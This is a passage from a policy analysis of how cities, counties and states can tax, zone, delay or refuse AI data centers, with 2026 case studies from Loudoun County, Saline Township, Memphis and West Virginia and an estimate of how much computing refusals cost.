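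At least one technology company has moved out of a city after opposing a local tax. Stripe, which processes online payments, campaigned against San Francisco's homelessness tax in 2018 and announced a year later that it would move its headquarters to South San Francisco. It said it needed more space.

Seattle has tried to tax its large employers twice. In May 2018 the city council voted unanimously to charge companies with more than $20 million in local revenue $275 a year per employee, to pay for housing and homeless services. Amazon, with about 45,000 employees in the city, would have owed roughly $12 million a year. Amazon had stopped planning a new tower while the council debated a higher rate, and resumed when the council settled on $275. But business groups began collecting signatures for a referendum, and the council repealed the tax on June 12, less than a month after passing it.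 In 2019, with the tax already repealed, Amazon decided to sublet another new building it had planned to occupy.

In July 2020 the council passed a much larger tax. Companies with Seattle payrolls of at least $7 million pay 0.7% to 2.4% of the wages of employees who earn $150,000 or more. The local chamber of commerce sued and lost. The tax raised more than $230 million in 2021, about five times the annual revenue the council had expected from the 2018 tax. Amazon kept its headquarters in the city, and Anthropic has since leased offices there, although its engineers are the kind of highly paid employees the tax covers.

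Two months after the 2020 vote, Amazon raised its hiring target for Bellevue, across the lake from Seattle, from 15,000 to 25,000 jobs. It had chosen Bellevue before the tax existed, and the pandemic had emptied offices in other cities too, so it is unclear how much the tax influenced the decision.

Research on jobs and investment suggests that local taxes drive away more business when companies can avoid them by moving a short distance. In *Who Benefits from State and Local Economic Development Policies?* (1991), the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed dozens of studies of business taxes. When a state or metropolitan area raised its taxes by 10% and others did not, business activity there eventually fell by about 1% to 6%. When a single suburb did so, activity fell by 10% to 30%, because companies could move a few miles and keep their workers and customers. These studies are old and mostly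 concern ordinary businesses, but they suggest that California could tax AI labs more heavily than San Francisco could before many jobs moved.

### Loudoun County's computers

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, D.C., claims the world's highest concentration of data centers. It taxes the buildings as real estate and the computers as business property. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the rate on equipment will stay at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value through 2027.

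Computers lose value quickly, so the tax on them falls each year. If the county assesses $1 billion of new chips at half their purchase price, it collects about $21 million in the first year. If the assessment then drops by a tenth of the purchase price each year, the tax falls to about $4 million in the fifth year. The total over five years is about $62 million, or 6.2% of the purchase price.

*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) puts Loudoun County's expected tax revenue from data centers this year at $1.3 billion. In fiscal year 2018, the county's computer tax raised $195.2 million, $40 million more than budgeted (Data Center Frontier, *The Data Center Dividend*). Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, calculated in *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025) that data centers supplied 38% of general fund revenue from less than 3% of the land. The Loudoun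 Coalition, a citizens' group, estimates in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) that they will supply 45% of local taxes in fiscal year 2027. Homeowners have benefited, since the property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in 2012 to $0.805.

A county has some leverage over data centers because their owners can't move the buildings. Prince William County raised its tax on computer equipment from $1.80 per $100 in 2022 to $3.70 two years later, as Potomac Local News reported. Its supervisors then agreed on $4.15, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). Developers kept building, and the county's *FY2027 Budget* (2026) estimates that 563 megawatts of data center capacity were under construction at the end of 2025. But the county had only matched neighboring Loudoun County's rate, so its experience doesn't show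 what would happen if a county charged far more than its neighbors. Owners also replace their chips every few years and can install the next ones somewhere cheaper.

Loudoun has also come to depend on the revenue. Older equipment yields less tax, so the county has had to keep approving new data centers to maintain its income, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). One retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop new data centers. Replacing all $1.3 billion in revenue would require roughly $3,000 per resident, including children.

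County supervisors see the danger of depending on data center taxes. In 2023 they created a reserve fund with a target of 10% of annual property tax revenue from data centers, or about five weeks of that revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The Loudoun Coalition describes the 2027 budget, which the supervisors backed unanimously, as part of a plan to stop the county's dependence from growing. But data centers account for 69% of the increase in taxes in that budget.

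Dependence can also affect what a county asks of its state. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, which cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Yet Loudoun's government supported extending the exemption, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun*. Loudoun gets the property tax, while taxpayers across Virginia bear most of the cost of the exemption. For the company, the exemption roughly offsets the property tax. Sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so a company buying $1 billion in chips saves about $60 million, nearly as much as Loudoun would collect on them over five years in the example above.

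### Tax breaks and the Port Washington vote

Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives for data centers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The article also describes a Brookings Institution report that found data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many supporters claim. Some centers need local contractors for years, while others provide work mainly during construction.

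Incentives also often go to companies that would have come anyway. In a 2018 review, Bartik estimated that typical incentives change the location of only 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. The share could be higher for data centers, which can operate in many places and employ few people, but his estimate was not about them.

Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city north of Milwaukee, approved a $458 million tax increment district for a $15 billion campus that the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI and Oracle. In such a district, a city sets aside the extra property tax from new development to pay for roads, pipes or incentives for that development. Before approving a district, Wisconsin officials must find that the development would not happen without it.

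Residents who sued over the district argued in their *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the city had relied on the developer's ability to look elsewhere, a reason that could justify a subsidy for almost any project. A judge dismissed the challenge in September 2026, according to *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026). The district's $458 million is about 3% of the campus's cost. That is too little to determine whether OpenAI gets a new data center, but it could decide which of two similar towns gets it.

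Opponents had also gathered more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance that requires voters to approve any new tax district above $10 million. Voters passed it 2,710 to 1,371 on April 7, 2026 (Wattles, 2026), but it does not affect the campus already under construction.

Business groups had sued in January to keep the question off the ballot. They argued that the legislature had already set out how cities approve these districts and that voters could not add a step. City officials responded that they largely agreed but had to hold the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year*. Judge Adam Gerol let the vote go ahead and dismissed the suit on October 19, according to *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* (Schulz, 2026). The ordinance therefore stands, though the main business group has said a higher court should review it.

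Under the ordinance, a developer that wants a large subsidy now needs the approval of a majority of voters, but one that can do without the subsidy needs only the usual permits to build.

### Taxes and safety practice

The tax a lab owes San Francisco does not depend on how thoroughly it tests its models. The city could offer a lower rate to labs that pass an independent safety audit, but a California court might treat the discount as a local rule on how labs manage catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. Chicago would have a better argument for such a discount, because the constitutional provision behind Illinois's ban on local AI rules does not cover the power to tax. But Illinois cities need the legislature's permission to tax income or occupations. Chicago does tax customers in the city who rent remote computing, which raises the price of using AI there but has little effect on how labs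 develop it.

Federal and state law also limit these taxes. Under the federal Constitution, a city may tax only a fair share of a company's interstate business, so San Francisco could not tax all of a lab's revenue. The Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, and a lab could use it to challenge a special tax on AI services sold online. Virginia's counties can tax computers only because the state legislature lets them, and the legislature could cap the rate.

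Supporters of local taxes can reply that the revenue could pay for oversight. The state office that receives incident reports under SB 53 was expected to need only a few million dollars a year, a small part of the imagined lab's $98 million. San Francisco could hire specialists to read the safety plans that labs publish, test the models the city buys and advise the city attorney on deceptive claims. None of this work requires power over training. Cambridge similarly made biotechnology companies share the cost of its inspectors. However, San Francisco had a deficit of about $600 million in 2026, so AI specialists would have to compete for money with hospitals and other services.

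A town can also require a developer to limit noise, use less water or publish the site's electricity use in return for a tax district. It could recover the money if the developer broke the agreement. Conditions on AI safety would be harder to arrange. Vantage does not train models, so Port Washington would have needed Vantage to include any such condition in its contracts with OpenAI. A lab that disliked the condition could give up a subsidy worth about 3% of the project or look for a town that asked for less.

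## Can a town that refuses a data center slow AI development?

One town's refusal usually delays a data center or sends it somewhere else, so it has little effect on the computing power available to AI labs. Many refusals at once could have a larger effect, and American voters have begun to favor them. By November 4, 2026, they had voted on 47 local data center measures and chosen tighter control in 46. But few of the places that have restricted data centers were likely to host a campus for training frontier models, and most of the public argument has been about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy.

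### How a town can refuse

A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the code allows data centers in a district by right, the town's staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards, without a vote. If it requires a special permit, also called a conditional use permit, a board holds a public hearing and may refuse or add conditions, but it must base its decision on criteria in the code. If the code doesn't allow data centers in the district at all, the developer must ask the elected board to rezone the land. Rezoning changes local law, so the board has the most freedom to refuse this kind of request. The biggest campuses need hundreds of acres, often farmland, so their developers often have to request rezoning.

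Many zoning codes are older than the data center industry and treat data centers as warehouses or offices. A council can amend its code to define data centers as a separate use and require a special permit for large ones. It can also adopt a moratorium, which pauses applications while it writes those rules. In California, a council can do this immediately by a four-fifths vote, at first for 45 days and for no more than two years in total. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation.

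Developers challenge moratoriums in court. The developer of a 100-megawatt data center planned for an old steel mill site in Gibraltar, Michigan, has sued the city (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). The developer says the city acted unlawfully when it imposed a one-year moratorium (CBS News, 2026, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*).

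Residents can sometimes overrule their council by referendum. In many states they can petition for a vote on a rezoning, because it is legislation, but not on a permit that merely applies existing law. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows how easily a petition can fail. The clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the disputed ordinance itself, and the mayor said the council could pass the same one again at the next meeting. But opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, collected 21,029 valid signatures, more than the 15,611 they needed.

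Water and noise rules are weaker tools. A town that owns its water system can limit or refuse a large new connection, and a noise ordinance can cap the sound level at the edge of a site. *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, ranks local measures by their likely effect. It puts bans and moratoria first, then special permits and zoning changes, with water and noise rules below them. It also notes that many current rules carry fines of around $1,000, which are too small to deter large data center companies.

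### Why approval usually settles the matter

A town that changes its mind after approving a data center can rarely stop it. In most states, a developer who holds a valid permit and has done substantial work in reliance on it gains a vested right to finish under the old rules. Other states protect developers sooner. Washington, for example, applies the rules in force on the day the developer files a complete building permit application. A developer and a town can also sign an agreement that freezes the rules for years. Without this protection, few lenders would finance a building that takes years to finish, because a newly elected local government could ban it during construction.

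The protection for existing buildings mainly covers zoning. A general rule on noise or air pollution can still apply to them, as the Cambridge ban on nerve agents did. But a town would need evidence of a local hazard, and it would have to apply the rule to other noisy or polluting businesses too.

Opponents therefore have to act early, when they often know least. Local Progress, a network of progressive local officials, says in its guide *No Buildout for Billionaires* that strategies are clearest before a town has approved a project. The guide advises officials to ban data centers outright if they can and to use a moratorium only if they need time. Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some places now act before any developer has applied. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 with no applications pending.

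### The votes of 2026

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local data center measures in 13 states in 2026, 41 of them scheduled for the November general election. The 46 results that favored tighter control include both restrictions that voters approved and pro-development proposals that they rejected.

This result doesn't mean that 98% of American towns oppose data centers, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized enough to collect signatures or persuade a council. Places that welcome the industry have less reason to hold a vote. In Box Elder County, Utah, the commissioners unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre project despite local protests, according to The Regulatory Review.

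Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, voted in June on a permanent ban on data centers. The early count showed 86% in favor, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026). The developer whose plan prompted the measure had already given up. San Diego's council unanimously backed a temporary moratorium on October 27, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). San Jose followed on November 17 and will use the time to write new standards, according to Menconi's *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (2026). Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027.

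### What the $156 billion figure counts

The best known measure of the opposition's success is the $156 billion in projects that it blocked or delayed in 2025. The figure comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained at the company 10a Labs, and covers 48 projects, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* says the figure is the sum of publicly disclosed project values, though the same page also gives a total of $152 billion. The figure combines blocked and delayed projects, and outsiders can't easily separate them because the company sells the detailed list. It also relies on the values developers announced, which may be far from what they would have spent.

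The total for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cites the tracker's second-quarter count of 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion in halted investment in the third quarter.

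Counts of outright cancellations are much smaller. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* found at least 25 in 2025, among nearly 100 projects that faced opposition. Those 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026, and that most of the other troubled projects were late.

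Local opposition was only one cause of the delays. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the 140 projects planned for 2026 to be delayed, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) also lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes.

### Frontier training sites and other data centers

The United States had about 4,080 data centers in late 2025, and most of them store files, run websites or handle company software. Few are big enough to train a frontier model. Counts of cancelled projects include both kinds. The average project in Data Center Watch's 2025 total was worth about $3.3 billion, compared with about $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's Port Washington campus will cost several times as much.

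*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consulting firm Carbon Direct, tries to count only AI projects. It includes a data center if the announced load is at least 100 megawatts or if the developer said it would serve AI. Local opposition canceled or stalled 46 such projects in 20 states between January 2024 and May 2026. The 15 that disclosed their capacity total 8.2 gigawatts, an average of about 550 megawatts. A few could therefore have become training sites. But a 100-megawatt data center has less than a tenth of the capacity at New Carlisle and would more likely serve customers than train models.

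Developers often use non-disclosure agreements to keep a tenant's name secret, so nobody outside the deal can tell what a site is for. A town that wanted to refuse only frontier training would have to demand that information, and the tenant could still change how it used the chips later.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis argues that most moratoria are in places that matter little to the industry. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, say that four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centers, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide halt, had less than 5 megawatts planned. They wrote in June, before San Diego, San Jose and Memphis acted, though only Memphis among those three is known for frontier training.

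### Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan. In 2025, the developer Related Digital asked its board to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center that Oracle and OpenAI would use. Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project, chant “no secret deals”* (2025) gives its planned size as 1.4 gigawatts, which is large enough to matter for frontier AI.

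The board refused by 4 votes to 1 on September 10. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department was not ready for it. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later.

The case against Saline Township rested on a Michigan rule against exclusionary zoning, which bars a township from excluding a legitimate land use altogether. The township's code had an industrial category that would have permitted a data center, but the township had not put any land in it. According to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*, the developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing." The township's lawyers also learned that the landowners would add a claim for money damages unless the case settled. One resident complained that the lawyers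 had frightened the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. The township attorney, Fred Lucas, had called such an outcome rare but possible.

About three weeks after refusing the project, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, voting against. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) quotes Lucas as saying that nobody should take the vote as support. The settlement became a consent judgment, which a court enforces like any other judgment.

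The township won substantial concessions from Related Digital, which may build on only 250 of the 575 acres and may not expand. The company may not cool the computers with water, must keep noise below 55 decibels, and must repair neighbors' wells if the site dries them out. It also agreed to pay $14 million at once for fire services, farmland and community projects, and at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million a year to schools. None of the reported terms concerns what OpenAI may train there.

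Opponents tried to undo the settlement, but a judge refused to let one resident intervene, as Planet Detroit reported. In 2026 the board voted 5–0 to return the land to agricultural zoning. The Sun Times News (2026) reports a warning at the meeting that the change would not stop the approved data center. The board still had some influence over money. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) reports that when the developer asked for a $147 million tax break in July, the township granted one about a ninth as large.

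Only the township's five-member board voted on the project, and its second vote allowed construction, although Fortune wrote that residents had voted against the project and that construction began anyway. The township had the authority to refuse, but it doubted that its refusal would survive in court. Its case would have been stronger if its zoning map had already set aside some industrial land where the board could say data centers were welcome. Lucas thought that other communities might have more room to resist. The refusal probably did little to slow AI development, since the dispute lasted about five weeks, from the refusal to the filing of the consent judgment.

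### Memphis and Southaven

Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built the Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024. The company used an empty appliance factory on industrial land, so it didn't need a rezoning, and it had the first 100,000 chips running in about four months. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. Neighbors and environmental lawyers objected that it was running them without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

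By then the company was preparing Colossus 2 in another Memphis warehouse, near the Mississippi border. xAI bought a former power plant site across the border in Southaven to supply much of the data center's power. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there as temporary equipment before it had a permit, and residents soon complained about the noise. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor announced that xAI would also put a data center in Southaven, as part of an investment of more than $20 billion.

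Memphis residents have no vote in Southaven, although the two cities share the same air. The move across the border also shows how easily a company can divide a project among governments, with the chips in one state and the generators in another. But the company went to Mississippi for power and a friendlier regulator more than a year before the Memphis council voted on a moratorium. Memphis had not refused anything by then, so the move is not an example of displacement.

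Gainor and Reiss (2026) report in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* that the Memphis city council voted on October 20, 2026, two weeks after a meeting on the subject led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall. An 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7 to 5 for a 135-day halt, which will end around March 2027 unless the council extends it. The city's draft law lists electricity demand, backup generators, water, noise and air quality among its concerns.

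The halt applies only to new approvals, so Colossus can keep running. Memphis also collects tax revenue from Colossus. West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* reports an agreement to invest a quarter of that revenue in communities within five miles of the site. The city proposed dividing the $3.3 million collected in fiscal 2026 among nine projects in those communities.

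### Where refused data centers go

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of data center construction, based on local filings and satellite images. In the six months to June 2026, its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%, and its forecast of how much others would build to rent out changed by less than 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that most canceled projects had no financing, equipment or grid connection. Experienced developers hold land in several places, and they increasingly withdraw a plan before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public defeat. They then refile it in a changed form or take it to a friendlier jurisdiction, so a project that opponents count as a victory in one county can later open in another.

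This evidence is good for 2026 but weak for later years, because the firm estimates that more than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data center. Most of the capacity that towns refused in 2025 and 2026 would have come online in 2028 or later, so a forecast for the end of 2026 leaves it out.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe a serious delay to a frontier site, Oracle's Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029. The project needed its own gas supply. State officials received about 7,155 comments on its air permits and ordered a hearing, another state agency refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Organized local opposition slowed each step, but state and federal governments made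 the decisions, and the delay did not require the county to refuse anything.

Singapore is the clearest foreign example of displacement. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity, about 7% of the national total in 2020. It lifted the halt in 2022 and the next year allocated only about 80 megawatts to four operators. Meanwhile, developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021 and several hundred in operation by late 2024, with far more planned or under construction.

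Singapore's refusal caused only part of that growth. Johor had cheap land and power, and the AI boom after 2022 brought more demand than Singapore could have met under any policy. The pause may even have brought more capacity to Johor than Singapore turned away, by helping Johor become a center of the industry. But Johor has begun to refuse projects too, and by late 2024 it had rejected nearly 30% of applications, largely to protect its water and power supplies.

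Displacement is harder to trace in the case of Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta planned a data center on 166 hectares of farmland. The town council approved the zoning in December 2021, but a party that opposed the project won the most votes in the local elections of March 2022. The Dutch Senate asked the national government, which owned part of the land, to delay the project. Meta suspended it in March and abandoned it in July.

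In the month of the suspension, Meta announced a data center at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. It is unclear whether this replaced the Dutch one, since a company of that size plans many sites at once. Later that year Meta scrapped part of an expansion in Denmark while it redesigned its data centers for AI, so it might not have built the Zeewolde data center as planned anyway. Zeewolde's voters, with help from national politicians, kept the data center out of their town, but Meta went on to build far larger campuses in the United States.

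A data center in orbit would need no local zoning approval, but orbit is not yet a realistic alternative for a developer that a town refuses, because nothing there compares with a frontier campus on the ground. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one large NVIDIA chip in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

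### How much computing a refusal costs

The loss from a refusal depends on how much of the capacity developers rebuild and how soon. Let *C* be the capacity of the refused campus, *d* the share that they rebuild elsewhere, *t* the delay in years before that share opens, and *T* the number of years for which the rest stays unbuilt. The rebuilt share is missing for *t* years, which costs *dCt*. The remaining share is missing for *T* years, which costs (1 − *d*)*CT*. Together,

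loss = *C*[(1 − *d*)*T* + *dt*].

Suppose a town refuses a 1-gigawatt campus, and developers replace 90% of its capacity after one year but leave the rest unbuilt for five years. In this invented example, the loss is 1 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.4 gigawatt-years, out of the 5 the campus would have supplied in that time. The one-year delay accounts for 0.9 of the 1.4, so a refusal can have some effect even if developers replace nearly all the capacity.

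The result depends on where else a developer can build. If the developer already owns a second site and rebuilds 95% within three months, the loss falls to about 0.5 gigawatt-years. If many towns refuse at once, so that developers rebuild only half and take two years, the loss rises to 3.5 gigawatt-years. Since the votes of 2026, refusals on that scale have become plausible. According to the AI Now Institute, a moratorium could push construction just across the county line or encourage neighboring communities to adopt their own protections.

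Even the larger losses are small compared with the industry's total capacity. Epoch AI put the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If capacity stayed at that level, it would supply 150 gigawatt-years over five years, and the hypothetical refusal would remove a little under 1% of that. The 25 projects that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 had a combined planned capacity of at least 4.7 gigawatts. Under the same assumptions, canceling them would remove about 6.6 gigawatt-years, or 4.4%. If capacity doubled every year, a 1% shortfall would delay the industry by about five days and a 4.4% shortfall by a little over three weeks. These estimates are probably too high, because some of the canceled projects would never have opened and capacity is growing.

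The loss could affect a single lab much more. One gigawatt was more than half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But without it, the company could have protected its research by serving fewer users or charging more, so it would have lost revenue before progress on its next model slowed.

The formula also applies only if buildings and power are what limit the labs. If chips are scarcer, the lab will install the same chips at another site and lose almost nothing from the refusal. Sites may matter, since Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. If they do, delaying an advanced project can set a lab back more than refusing one at the start. If the New Mexico campus opens two years late, the lab will lose 2 gigawatt-years for each gigawatt planned there, compared with 1.4 in the hypothetical refusal, even if the developer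 eventually builds everything it planned.

### What the voters were deciding

These measures contain little about AI. The stated aim of Monterey Park's ban was to protect air quality, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher utility rates. Boise cited electricity, water, land, noise, heat and emissions. Gizmodo reports that water was the most common objection in Heatmap's data, followed by energy use and electricity prices.

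Gutierrez reached a somewhat different answer by analyzing nearly 500 documents from seven canceled projects. The most consistent complaint was about secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements, undisclosed tenants and private negotiations. Protesters in Saline made the same complaint when they chanted "no secret deals." Gutierrez also mentioned wider worries about AI's role in society, but they did not dominate.

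The 46 results therefore should not be treated as votes to slow AI. A voter worried about higher bills may be satisfied if the developer pays for its own power plant, and one worried about water may accept a data center that uses air cooling. Neither concession would satisfy someone who wants fewer frontier models.

The official record may understate concern about AI, though. Courts expect zoning decisions to be based on land use, so a careful town attorney will advise the board to talk about noise and traffic even if some members are more worried about superintelligence. Voters on a ballot measure can also choose only yes or no, and they can vote yes for reasons its text doesn't mention.

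### Siting fights as a way to slow AI

Some activists want to use local power against the AI industry itself. Local Progress describes the construction boom as a corporate strategy to embed AI in every part of life and says it is not inevitable. In its guide, the group urges officials to coordinate with neighboring towns, which would make it harder for a rejected project to move elsewhere.

The best argument for this approach is that towns already have the power to use it. Although California's SB 53 stops San Francisco from licensing a training run, a California county can still refuse to rezone land for a data center, and a refusal is easy to enforce. People who think AI is advancing too fast for safety research may value even a few weeks' delay, and they can hope that repeated refusals will persuade higher levels of government to act. New York's governor has already imposed a temporary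 statewide moratorium.

Opponents reply that blocking data centers affects careful labs as much as careless ones, and data centers for hospital records as much as frontier training sites. It may also strengthen the largest companies, because they can afford land in several counties and lawyers in each, while a smaller competitor may have only one site. Developers who can't get a grid connection where they want one may turn to gas turbines, as xAI did, and some projects may move to countries where neighbors and American safety laws have little influence.

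Data centers that one town refuses may also move to communities with less power to refuse them. Gutierrez found that the communities that defeated AI data centers were close to the national average, though slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Almost none were poor or had many nonwhite residents. If the refused projects are built in such places instead, the successful towns will have moved the noise and pollution there, with little change in what the labs develop.

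A council that openly tried to slow AI would also risk losing in court, as Oakland did over nuclear weapons. Officials who want to slow AI therefore have a reason to leave that aim out of the ordinance, which keeps their voters from debating it.

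## What can a locality do when a higher government controls the computing power?

A higher government can take decisions about computing power away from a locality without owning the chips. A state legislature can forbid local limits on data centers, a public university can build where it is exempt from local zoning, and a national government can use its own land or overrule a council's refusal. In these cases, local officials can usually still delay or bargain, for example through their control over the water supply. They have no say over machines that a foreign government owns or directs abroad.

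Governments own only a small part of the computing power used for AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. El Capitan, which the US government uses for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts, roughly 3% of the figure for the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana. The sceptic's claim that higher governments control computing power is therefore mostly wrong about ownership. It is much stronger as a claim about legal authority, because a state can regulate every private data center within its borders and stop its counties from doing so.

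### State bans on local limits

In 2025, West Virginia passed a particularly broad ban on local regulation of certain data centers. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, counties and municipalities may not adopt or enforce any rule that limits "in any way" the construction, expansion or operation of a data center that the state has certified as "high impact." These data centers are exempt from local zoning, noise limits, lighting rules, building inspections and licenses. Legislators also wrote that they meant to occupy the whole field, so a county can't easily argue that the law leaves room for local rules.

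A certified data center must still follow the state building code, pay property tax at the ordinary rates, and pay for utilities and services such as fire protection. But *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), a fact sheet from the advocacy group West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, reports that the state now takes most of the property tax revenue. A West Virginia county can therefore end up without the zoning power that Loudoun County, Virginia, has over its data centers and without most of the money Loudoun gets from them.

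The West Virginia Legislature's *Data Centers* requires the state's secretary of commerce to confirm a qualifying data center's certification within 14 days of receiving its notice. The company can also exempt information it gives the state from public records requests by marking it confidential.

The West Virginia legislature gave national security as one reason for promoting data centers. It found that China is trying to lead the world in them, and that their concentration in Loudoun County is a vulnerability that invites cyberattacks and espionage. These are reasons to spread data centers over more places, but they hardly explain why a county should not limit the noise from one. If one of the state's 55 counties refused a data center, 54 others would remain. The legislature also advertised the state as having the least restrictive regulation in the country, which suggests that legislators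 wanted to attract developers as well as protect the nation.

Counties have been trying to find out what powers they still have. In September 2026, after Google announced a data center in Putnam County, the county's commissioners passed a resolution saying they expect developers to pay the full cost of their utilities, protect water, and reduce light and noise (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). Jordan Charbonneau, who lives on an off-grid farm in the county, called the resolution a good sign but doubted it would have any effect under the state law. A gas pipeline for a data center in neighboring Mason County is due to cross the farm.

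Federal rules require Berkeley County to control stormwater, which involves reviewing plans and inspecting sites, but the state ban seemed to stop it from inspecting a certified data center, so the county worried about breaking federal law. *County wants more specifics on local control of high-impact data centers* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that the county sent the attorney general a ten-page letter asking what it should do, and that the attorney general declined to give an opinion, citing pending litigation. *As county officials navigate loss of local control at data center sites* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that state regulators did say the county's stormwater duties still stand. A state legislature cannot release a county from federal law, so duties of this kind leave local inspectors a little authority despite the ban.

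Others want to overturn the ban or repeal it. Residents of Warwood, a Wheeling neighborhood, sued the organization behind a planned data center and raised constitutional questions. The Intelligencer's *Attorney General Intervenes in Suit Against Warwood Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the attorney general joined the case on the state's behalf. A bill to restore local control went to a legislative committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50's *WV SB658* (2026) records no progress after that. As of late October, none of the certified projects had gone into service, so the ban had not yet added any computing power.

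Pennsylvania's legislators have proposed weaker measures. More than 2,500 cities, boroughs and townships there have zoning power, and Sum and Woluchem (2026), in *Pennsylvania’s Power*, argue that four bills would erode it. The bills differ a great deal:

- House Bill 502 would let a state board override local zoning for large power plants and energy storage. A township could still refuse a data center, though perhaps not the power plant built to supply it.
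- Senate Bill 991 would let developers start building on sites chosen by the state before they had their state permits. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority* (2026) explains that the municipality would presumably still issue a zoning clearance, but the state's environmental department would oversee the land development approval, construction and inspections.
- Senate Bill 939 would speed up permits. Its original text also overrode local zoning, but an amendment removed that part.
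- House Bill 2151 would create a model zoning ordinance for data centers. It passed the House in April 2026, and municipalities could adopt all of the model, part of it or none, as Gundlach explains in *PA's Proposed Zoning Framework Could Reshape the Data Center Approval Landscape*.

Sum and Woluchem worry that even a voluntary model would narrow what municipalities feel able to do. That could happen if developers cited the model in court as the standard for a reasonable rule, but a township could still ignore it. Pennsylvania House Democrats complained in 2026 that the Senate's majority leader had refused to hold votes on individual data center bills.

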